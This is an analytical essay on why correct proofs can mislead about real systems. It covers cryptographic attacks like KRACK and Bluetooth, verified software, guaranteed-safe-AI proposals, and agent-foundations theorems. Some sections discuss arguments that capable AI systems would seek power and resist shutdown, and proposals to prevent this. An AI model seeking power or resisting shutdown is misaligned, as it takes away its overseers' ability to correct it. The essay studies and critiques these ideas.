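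A kernel can now check a proof without anyone learning anything from the checking. Con-leche took just over three minutes to check the Riemann proof, while number theorists will probably need years to absorb it. AI can shorten a proof and help explain it, as it did here, but each person who wants to understand the result still has to spend time on it. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, concludes that a community's shared understanding, not correctness, is now scarce. Lehalle reports that automated submissions have so overwhelmed several journals that they have stopped evaluating new manuscripts.

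In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao proposed that mathematicians give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes refereeing, exposition and finding the right proof to replace the first one. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog, similarly advises students to aim to understand, not to be first to prove something by pressing a button. Changing what earns credit would draw more people to this work but would not give them more time for it. The Riemann hypothesis is famous enough to attract readers anyway, but most of the 722 manuscripts are not, and a kernel may accept some of their theorems long before anyone takes the time to understand them.

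## Correct theorems and mistaken conclusions about real systems

The Riemann hypothesis is about numbers. Once a kernel has accepted a proof of a faithful statement, mathematicians have what they wanted to know, even if they do not understand it. But people also prove theorems to learn about things outside mathematics, such as Wi-Fi networks, compilers or AI systems, and then they need a further premise that no kernel can check:

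1. Theorem: every system that satisfies assumptions A has property P.
2. Bridging premise: this real system satisfies A, and P is the property people care about.
3. Conclusion: this real system has the property people care about.

A bridging premise is the unproved claim that a theorem's assumptions and terms fit the real system people apply it to. Checking the theorem gives no evidence for this claim, because the proof is about a mathematical object and would be valid even if the real system did not exist. For example, the angles of any triangle in a plane add up to 180 degrees. Someone who walks from the North Pole to the equator, follows the equator a quarter of the way round the world and walks back to the pole has made a triangle with three right angles, which add up to 270 degrees. The theorem is still correct, but the premise that it applies to this triangle is false because the Earth's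 surface is not a plane.

A bridging premise can also fail because P is the wrong property. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) recalls a colleague who had a formula that was supposed to mean that his operating system had no leaks. Lipton showed him on a blackboard that every function satisfies the formula. A proof of it would have been correct but would have given no information about the operating system.

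### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

In 2017 the WPA2 standard protected modern Wi-Fi networks. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the router. This "four-way handshake" confirms the identity of both devices and gives them a fresh encryption key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists the reasons for thinking WPA2 secure. Researchers had proved that the key stays secret, and others had proved that the encryption is secure. For more than a decade, the only attack anyone had found was guessing passwords.

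Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens then found one, known as KRACK:

1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key and starts to encrypt packets of data, numbering them as it goes.
2. An attacker within range blocks the phone's reply.
3. The router has received no reply, so it sends the third message again.
4. The phone installs the same key a second time and restarts the numbering.

The restart matters because the phone encrypts each packet by adding it to a keystream, a string of bits computed from the key and the packet number. The bits add without carrying, so 1 + 1 is 0. If the packet is 1011 and the keystream is 0110, the phone sends 1101. An attacker who can guess that the packet was 1011 adds it to 1101 and gets the keystream, 0110. Knowing the keystream is normally useless, since the next packet has a new number and a new keystream. But after a restart, the phone uses 0110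 again, and the attacker can read whatever the phone encrypts with it.

Both theorems were correct. The attacker never learns the key, as the proof about the handshake guarantees. But that proof's model didn't include the step in which a device installs the key, so it could not rule out a device installing the same key twice, and the proof about encryption assumed that packet numbers never repeat. People had wrongly concluded that if the key was secret, the messages would be too. Some Linux and Android devices were even more vulnerable, because their software erased the key from memory after installing it, as a remark in the standard seemed to suggest, and so the second time they installed a key made entirely of zeros.

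Vanhoef found the problem while putting off another paper. He was rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code, noticed the line that installs the key, and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. He tested several manufacturers' products and reported the problem to them, but he wasn't convinced that the weakness was in the standard, and not just in their code, until he heard from them. In 2018 he and Piessens found ways to bypass their own countermeasures and proposed better ones. Other researchers learned from the attack that a formal model had to let packet numbers repeat, and they built one that did. The attacks appeared in this model when they left the countermeasures out, and they could prove that the keys stay secret when certain countermeasures were in place.

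### A gap in the proof for OAEP

The mistake can also be in the theorem. RSA encryption uses a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a private key can reverse. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of scrambling a message with random bits before applying such a function. The combination, RSA-OAEP, became an industry standard, partly because people believed that OAEP had been proved secure against an attacker who wants to learn about one encrypted message and can get any other encrypted message decrypted.

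In *OAEP Reconsidered*, first circulated in 2000, Shoup pointed out that no complete proof of OAEP's security had ever appeared. Bellare and Rogaway had correctly proved that OAEP is "plaintext aware", meaning roughly that nobody can produce a valid encrypted message without already knowing what is in it. They claimed without proof that this gives the security people wanted. A 1998 paper proved that it does, but for a new definition of plaintext awareness that nobody had shown OAEP to meet.

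To see what was missing, let x be the message followed by a run of zeros, let r be a random string, and let ⊕ stand for adding bits without carrying. OAEP uses two scrambling functions, G and H:

> s = G(r) ⊕ x
> t = H(s) ⊕ r

The encrypted message is f applied to s and t together. To decrypt it, the holder of the private key reverses f, recovers r as H(s) ⊕ t and then x as G(r) ⊕ s, and rejects the result if the zeros are missing.

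Bellare and Rogaway argued that anyone who watches what an attacker feeds into G and H can work out the messages the attacker has encrypted, so decrypting them tells the attacker nothing new. Shoup imagined an attacker who knows s and t for the target message. This attacker flips some of the message bits in s to get s′ and sets t′ = t ⊕ H(s) ⊕ H(s′). Decrypting the altered version recovers the same r, and therefore yields the target message with those bits flipped. The attacker can then flip them back. The attacker has never computed G(r), so someone watching the inputs to G and H could not have worked out the message.

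This does not break OAEP, because the attacker has to reverse f to find s and t. A security proof has to show how to use any successful attacker to reverse f, but watching this one reveals only s, not t. Shoup also showed that no proof of the standard kind, which treats both the attacker and f as black boxes, can fill the gap for functions in general.

RSA happens to have extra structure that helps. Shoup sketched a proof for one version of it, and Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues (2000) proved the remaining cases in *RSA-OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*, using the fact that finding s alone is as hard for RSA as reversing the whole function. The industry standard was therefore sound, but for a reason its designers had not given. A careful reader found the gap before any attacker exposed it, just as Heawood found the flaw in Kempe's argument by reading it.

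The repaired theorem applies to a real device only if the device meets the theorem's assumptions, and some real devices did not. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, describe an attack that Manger published in 2001 on one version of RSA-OAEP. The theorem assumes that an attacker who submits an invalid message learns only that it is invalid. Real devices could take different times to reject different messages, or return different errors, and Manger used this extra information to decrypt messages. The proof also treats G and H as perfectly random functions, but real devices use ordinary computer programs instead.

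### Verified compilers and verified servers

People have tested software with machine-checked proofs alongside software without them, a comparison that cryptography mostly lacks. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced faulty code without warning.

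The CompCert compiler has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the original program should. Csmith produced a program that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that can only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but CompCert's code gave the result as false because it did not treat −1 as negative. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which prepares a program for the verified stages but had not been verified itself.

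Two more bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has a 16-bit field for a number that cannot go below −32,768. The model did not include this limit, and CompCert produced an instruction with −44,432, which the assembler, a separate program, rejected. CompCert's theorem was correct, but it was about a model that allowed a wider range of numbers than the real processor does.

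Yang and colleagues were most struck that CompCert had no bugs in its middle stages, which rewrite programs to run faster, when all the other compilers had bugs there. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no case in which the version then under development produced wrong code. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of the front end. In a comment on Regehr's post *Trust, But Verify*, a developer reported that Csmith later found cases in which newer versions stopped with an internal error. Such errors do not contradict the theorem, which is about the code the compiler produces.

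In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They also ran tests, and found 16 bugs in all. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools.

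Verdi's shim layer assumed that a server reading from the network receives a whole request at once. If only part of a request arrived, the server crashed. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent data by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could make a server apply an old update again, so that a user saw the reply to a request but not the request itself.

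Some of the other bugs would have let people verify incorrect programs. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off IronFleet's protection against carrying out the same request twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require the protection. IronFleet's developers said they had never meant the specification to require it. They had a different understanding of "linearizability", the property they had proved, and added a comment to the code to make this clear. In another case, the tool that ran the verifier misread the verifier's output after a crash and reported that every program was correct, even one that asserted a falsehood.

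In more than eight months, Fonseca and colleagues found no mistake in how the systems carried out their protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs of that kind. As with CompCert, the proofs worked for the code they covered, and the trouble was mostly in a few hundred lines connecting that code to its surroundings. Servers have more of this connecting code than a compiler does, because they have to handle lost packets, full buffers and computers that crash while writing to a disk. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes a similar point about Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in making this point, but it is right that a verified design does not stop programmers from making wrong assumptions when they write the code.

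### The provable-security debate

Cryptographers have argued for two decades about how much their proofs show. Koblitz and Menezes (2004), in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, wrote that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics has limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and often produces misleading papers. Goldreich (2006), a leading figure in cryptographic theory, replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that these claims were "utterly wrong".

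The argument reached a wider audience in 2007, when Koblitz published *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography* in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He and Menezes later collected the angry replies on a web page named after the article. Jonathan Katz called the article "snobbery at its purest". Wigderson, in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, complained of baseless charges. Aaronson (2007), in *My take on the Koblitz affair*, joked that computer scientists should feel honoured to receive the contempt mathematicians once reserved for physicists.

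In the most useful reply, a letter to the *Notices*, Boaz Barak objected that Koblitz had generalised from a handful of anecdotes. He said that security proofs are standard mathematical proofs, no more likely to give false confidence than proofs in calculus. This is true of the theorems, but an engineer can also get false confidence from calculus by applying it to a bridge whose loads differ from those in the equations. Most of Koblitz and Menezes's complaints are about this kind of mismatch between the mathematics and the real system.

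Their 2019 overview divides a security result into four parts: a description of the protocol, a definition of what the attacker wants and can do, assumptions (for example, that factoring large numbers is hard), and the proof. Mathematicians can settle whether the proof is correct by checking it. But the description and the definition also have to match real devices and real attackers, and clever attackers look for mismatches.

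In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that a Bluetooth method for connecting two devices is secure. Nine years later Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. In this method, each device sends the other a point on a curve. Both then display a six-digit number computed partly from these points, and their owner checks that the numbers match. In Lindell's version of the protocol, the six digits depend on both coordinates of each point, but in the real one they depend only on the x-coordinates, so an attacker can change both y-coordinates to 0 without affecting the display. Each device multiplies the altered point it receives by its own secret random number, and if that number is even, many devices end up with a key of 0. The attacker then knows the key whenever both numbers are even, which happens a quarter of the time.

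Koblitz and Menezes also point out that a correct proof can guarantee too little. Suppose a proof shows that anyone who breaks a system can factor a certain number with 2⁴⁰ times as much work. If factoring the number takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the theorem guarantees only that breaking the system takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second could finish in about 18 minutes. Shoup made the same criticism of the general proofs for OAEP and for his own improved version. Those proofs gave no meaningful guarantee for the 1,024-bit RSA keys then in use.

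Despite the quarrel, Koblitz and Menezes acknowledged in 2019 that proofs force designers to be precise and rule out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the others. They would rather call proofs "arguments", a word that encourages people outside the speciality to ask questions. That seems sensible, but Barak's objection about anecdotes still has some force, because a list of failures does not show how often proofs mislead people or whether protocols without proofs do any better. Lindell had offered his proof partly because people kept finding weaknesses in unproved protocols.

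Further letters could hardly have settled this, since the two sides mostly agreed about which theorems were true. Bridging premises improved when somebody examined or attacked a real system. Vanhoef and the reviewers of the verified servers began by reading code, which is a form of criticism, but they then had to run it to test their suspicions. Euclid's readers never needed such tests, because a theorem about primes is already about what they wanted to understand.

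### Guaranteed safe AI

Some AI researchers want proofs about systems far more complicated than a Wi-Fi router. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or does so with at least a certain probability. The proposal fits the schema closely:

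1. Theorem: in the world model, the AI system meets the safety specification.
2. Bridging premise: the world model is accurate enough, and whatever meets the specification is safe.
3. Conclusion: the AI system is safe.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model is a set of equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin and food, and the specification is that blood sugar almost never falls to a dangerous level. The verifier produces a correct proof that the system meets the specification. But exercise also lowers blood sugar, and the equations have no term for it, so the proof does not show that the pump is safe for a patient who goes for a run.

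The main objection is that nobody can prove a world model adequate, because the world is not a mathematical object. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that we can expect at most guarantees about rough approximations of how AI systems behave in the physical world, over short periods. The problem is worse for the systems that worry people most, because they would act on human societies and living things, and we have no models of these remotely as good as our models of processors.

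Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees hold only relative to the world model. They reply that the model need only cover whatever matters to the specification, and that it can be deliberately cautious, allowing a range of outcomes where the right one is uncertain. People can inspect it and test its predictions. Supporters also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler, safer one if events contradict the model.

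This is a good reply to the demand for certainty, and it would make many systems safer. But a cautious range helps only with factors the modeller has thought to include. A modeller who allows for exercise of any intensity will cover the run and may still forget about alcohol. The handshake's model left out key installation entirely, so it had no estimate of how often phones reinstall keys that could have been made more cautious. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because a network could have detected repeated packet numbers only if someone had thought to look for them.

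Bengio and another group of colleagues addressed part of this problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They proposed a "Scientist AI" that would produce many theories to explain its data and track its uncertainty about them, instead of relying on a single world model. It could be suitably hesitant when its theories disagree, but it would still be overconfident if they all left out the same thing, much as three readers with the same blind spot would all miss the same error.

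Since then, AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sees this as a way for people to oversee AI systems whose arguments are too long to read. A proof checker would check the argument, and people would check only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. This works well for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement takes one line. Miranda thinks it could extend to most of what we care about, even love, and discusses Gödel's theorem as a possible limit. But Gödel's theorem limits what people can prove, and none of these cases went wrong because a true statement had no proof. Someone who understood every line of the statement about the insulin pump would still have to find out how patients' bodies respond to exercise.

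The false premise about Wi-Fi lasted for over a decade and the one about Bluetooth for nine years, and manufacturers could issue patches once somebody exposed them. Dalrymple and colleagues are concerned about AI systems that might do irreversible harm the first time they fail. People would have to attack and test such systems beforehand, in settings where a failure does little damage, and those settings may differ from the world in ways nobody has thought of.

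## Theorems and concepts in agent foundations

Some researchers want to understand very capable AI systems mathematically before anyone builds one, rather than learn from its failures. Agent foundations seeks mathematical accounts of agency, such as belief, choice and self-reference, to help make advanced AI safe. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Mathematicians can check the field's proofs like any others, but this does not settle the conclusions its researchers also want to draw about real agents.

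### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked in *Logical Induction* how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because only someone who already knew every logical truth could follow its rules perfectly. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone who follows the rules perfectly must therefore be as sure of the digit as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, even if they have never calculated it.

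Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. Each day a slow process of deduction adds to a list of theorems, as mathematicians might add machine-checked proofs to a database. Computer programs called traders buy or sell shares based on the prices.

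Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the sentence is on the list of theorems, each new share costs 50 cents and is worth $1. The trader's profit then grows without limit, although it risked only what it paid for shares before the theorem appeared.

Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true or false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems listed so far. The trader exploits the market if, over all the days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

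A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms imply that at least one of two sentences is true but cannot settle either. A trader spends $5 on ten shares of each, at 20 cents for one and 30 cents for the other. Once "one or the other is true" is proved, the shares are together worth at least $10.

The main theorem is that, for any such process of deduction, a computer program can produce prices that no efficient trader exploits. The program combines more and more traders into one large trader, and each day it searches for prices at which this large trader would not trade. Such prices might not exist for sentences about the market itself, such as "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". This sentence is true and worth buying if its price is 40 cents, but false and worth selling if its price is 60 cents. A trader that switched abruptly from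 buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders to change their trades continuously as prices change, so that a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

Many other results follow, often by short arguments. One is that the price of every sentence eventually settles down. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents for ever, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40. But no efficient trader can exploit the market, so the price cannot go on swinging like this. (The full proof replaces this abrupt strategy with a smooth one.)

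A logical inductor also learns patterns before deduction confirms them. If a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the inductor will eventually give the nth theorem a probability close to 100% by day n, even if the proof takes far longer to appear. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the inductor learns to give each digit far into the expansion a 10% chance of being a 7.

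### Seventeen requirements for good reasoning

These proofs show that logical inductors exist and have certain properties, but they do not settle whether logical induction is a good account of reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 things that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their method to meet only two of these (that a computer can carry it out and that no efficient trader can exploit it) and found that it met ten more. They conclude that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning".

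The fact that so much follows from one simple condition is good evidence for their conclusion, but not a proof of it. Their method fails some of the other requirements. It is far too slow to use, and it cannot direct its effort towards the questions that matter for a decision. It also does not always become certain of a general claim as it sees more cases confirmed, and no computable method can do this while keeping its beliefs consistent in the long run. Someone who thinks one of these requirements is essential could accept the proofs and still reject logical induction as an account of good reasoning.

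The theorems are also hard to apply because their guarantees hold only "eventually". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. A logical inductor could therefore give "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of zero for its first trillion days, and no finite record of an AI system's beliefs could show whether the system was a logical inductor.

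Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and hope that it will inspire usable methods, as earlier ideal theories of prediction did. Logical inductors form beliefs but do not make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) built on the idea in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, which gives an account of decisions for agents that do not know every logical truth. Roughly, their agent keeps testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards and follows the ones that yield the predicted rewards.

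Proof assistants can check work of this kind too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a result about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. A theorem by Martin Löb gets them out:

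1. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P is true.
3. The formal system in which the FairBots look for proofs can itself prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if P has a proof, then P is true" also proves P.
5. So P has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalised this kind of argument in Lean. Lean's kernel can therefore check the proof that such programs cooperate, but it cannot check whether real AI agents will read each other's code and act on proofs about it.

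### The expected-utility theorem

The longest dispute over a theorem in this field began with an economics theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns agents that choose between lotteries, which assign probabilities to outcomes. Writers on AI safety later used it to argue that capable AI systems would be dangerous.

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to a week at the sea, 6 to a week in the mountains and 0 to a week at home. An even chance of the sea or home has an expected utility of 5, so an agent that maximises expected utility will choose the mountains over that gamble.

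The theorem has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the agent prefers X to Y, prefers Y to X, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z), whenever p is between 0 and 1.
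- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of X and Z.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there are utilities for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Mathematicians have long accepted the proof.

The argument about AI adds a claim about what happens to agents that break the axioms. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sums up the argument roughly as follows:

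1. According to certain "coherence theorems", an agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

Writers often went on to suggest that such systems would probably seek power and resist being shut down.

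A simple example shows why people found the claim about dominated strategies plausible. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and will pay a cent for each swap it likes. If it starts with X, it will pay to swap X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X. It then has X again but is three cents poorer, and it is willing to repeat the same swaps. Philosophers call this a money pump.

### The egg and the wedding album

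Thornley objected that nobody had proved a theorem of the kind the argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern dominated strategies. Other cited theorems concern an agent's beliefs and do not constrain its preferences. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

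Thornley concentrated on completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one once it contains an extra dollar. But someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg may not help. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates the completeness axiom. The agent may still pick one of the two if it has to, but that doesn't show a preference.

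The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents of this kind too, in 1997. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but ranks neither against B. It starts with A. Somebody offers it B in exchange, and since it does not prefer A to B, it may accept. Somebody then offers it A-minus for B, and it may accept that too. If it makes both trades, it ends up with the egg alone, although it could have kept the dollar by refusing to trade.

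Thornley pointed out that the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. It could follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, the agent would refuse A-minus because it prefers A. It keeps the album and has lost nothing by its own standards, since it never ranked the album below the egg and the dollar.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley shows that this cannot happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will face, and it can work out what it would do later. Suppose the agent has turned down option A and must now choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also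 be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would never have turned A down.

Agents with incomplete preferences can therefore escape this money pump and others like it. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson had published money-pump arguments for all four axioms in 2022, but his arguments for the three axioms other than completeness assume that preferences are complete, so they do not apply to these agents.

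### Replies to Thornley

A critic in the discussion under Thornley's post replied that coherence theorems plainly exist, and proved one. Suppose an agent has a price it would pay to move between any two possible worlds, and no round trip costs it money overall. If it would pay to go from X to Y, and pay again to go from Y to Z, then it will go back to X only if somebody pays it. The critic noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because it gives the agent a price for every move. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles in the agent's preferences, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility.

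By the end they agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had merely left out an assumption when they put a theorem into English. Another reply to Thornley compared his title to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Kenneth Arrow's theorem has assumptions. That is a fair complaint about the title, but Arrow's theorem also applies only to voting systems that meet its assumptions. Thornley thought the error had lasted more than a decade, though anyone could have found it by looking up the theorems.

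*Let's look for coherence theorems* turned the informal claim into a precise conjecture about games and refuted it with a counterexample. A player can either refuse to play and get nothing, or name a whole number. The player loses if the number matches a hidden one and wins otherwise. Refusing is not dominated, because any number the player names could be the hidden one. But refusing never maximises expected utility. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so whatever probabilities the player gives them, some are extremely unlikely to be the hidden one. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, the player can do better than refusing by naming a number with less than one chance in two million of being the hidden one.

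This example does not depend on a preferential gap, since the player ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing. One commenter still thought it was a mistake to refuse every good bet just because it might lose, but could not explain why without assuming that people should maximise expected utility.

Another commenter questioned how well Thornley's rule would work in practice. Someone might turn down a first suitor, find all the later ones worse, and refuse them all because of the rule. If this person cannot rank staying single against marriage, the result is not dominated, but it may not be a success either. Thornley's proof does not cover this case, because the person did not know in advance who would come along. Real agents rarely know all their future options, so the rule protects them less well than it protects the agent in the proof.

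*Why Not Subagents?* reports a different reply, that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to change themselves in ways that fill the gaps. Such an agent can be pictured as a committee of two, Ann and Bob, each with a veto. One trade would gain Ann $10 and cost Bob $1, and another would gain Bob $10 and cost Ann $1. If the trades arrive separately, Bob vetoes the first and Ann vetoes the second. If they agree beforehand to accept both, each gains $9. If they extend the agreement to every trade that gains one of them more than it costs the other, the committee will in effect rank all options by the sum of their gains, so its preferences will be complete. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker similarly expects highly capable AI systems not to pass up free valuables.

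This is a good reason to expect some agents to fill the gaps in their preferences, but it applies best to agents that refuse every trade they cannot rank as an improvement, and Thornley's agent can accept such trades. The question matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems that do not resist being shut down. The proposal would fail if capable systems always filled these gaps.

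*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that coherence arguments are weaker than alignment writers have often assumed. It cites Petersen's formal version of Thornley's reply, and Bales's argument that behaving like an expected-utility maximiser can have significant drawbacks and bring only limited benefits.

The people in this dispute disagreed about whether capable AI systems will have preferences that satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Nobody doubted the theorem itself. Money pumps are arguments that such systems will satisfy the axioms. Even if they do, the theorem does not show that they will be dangerous. For example, a machine that prefers being switched off to any other outcome can satisfy all four axioms. An argument for danger also needs to establish what the system values, or show that systems with many different values would behave in similar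 ways.

### Rewards and the off switch

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Suppose an agent can let somebody switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, or can stay on and then pick any of three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the optimal policy is to stay on in the other 18, or three quarters. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that optimal policies tend to keep options open in environments with suitable symmetries.

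Turner has since warned people against using these theorems to predict what trained AI systems will do. The theorems are about optimal policies, and training on a reward does not generally produce a policy that is optimal for it. Developers also don't choose rewards at random, so a result about most rewards may not hold for the ones they use. As with expected utility, the mathematics was sound, but readers too readily assumed that it described real systems.

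### Neither mathematics nor science

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as "not really math, not really science". Its researchers want to understand something in the real world but work almost entirely with mathematics. They are still looking for the right mathematical objects. Altair reads textbooks, paces, tries to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. The powerful agents Altair wants to understand do not exist yet, and would be too dangerous to build just to study. Altair also thinks that current AI models do not show the relevant behaviour, and that researchers already have enough information about agents but do not understand it well enough.

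Altair compares the field to the early theory of computation. In 1936, before modern computers existed, Alan Turing worked out what a machine can and cannot compute, apparently without running experiments. He needed some experience of calculation to find the right concepts, but after that he could make progress by thinking.

An anonymous commenter replied that researchers need experiments to find out whether their mathematics describes anything real. People remember the few pieces of abstract mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The commenter also pointed out that humans and current AI models are both partly agent-like and can already be studied. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about future machines. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat mathematical theory, and agency may be more like what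 sociologists study.

Another commenter, aysja, defended conceptual work by listing ideas that came largely from thinking, including Galileo's principle of relativity, Einstein's account of simultaneity and Turing's machines. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a low success rate does not show that conceptual work is a bad method. The anonymous critic answered that the physical theories succeeded only because scientists later tested them.

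Another critic, who studied French philosophy before turning to AI alignment, compares some of the field's writing to continental philosophy. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan wrote his theories in algebraic symbols, which made them look rigorous but no more precise. The critic worries that researchers in agent foundations sometimes do the same with a metaphor, for example by giving an exact definition of the "boundary" between an agent and its surroundings when the underlying idea is only approximate. Readers replied that several researchers state their assumptions clearly, and that the critic seemed to be accusing the field of both too little rigour and too much.

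Defenders of theorems hope for guarantees that will still hold as AI systems become more capable, when experience with weaker systems may be a poor guide. One defender wants to start with theorems that assume very little, check by experiment that the assumptions hold, and only then build on them. A sceptic imagined how even this might go wrong. A team gives a correct proof that a training method produces a safe AI system, but the proof uses equations in which the system changes smoothly. Real training proceeds in small jumps, and at a critical point one of these carries the system in the wrong direction and makes it dangerous.

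The analogy with computation is the best argument for working without experiments. Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in very different ways, then proved that their definitions picked out the same functions. This was strong evidence that they had found the right concept. Researchers in agent foundations have not yet shown that different definitions of agency agree in a similar way. Logical induction meets twelve requirements, which is a step in that direction, but only for one part of reasoning.

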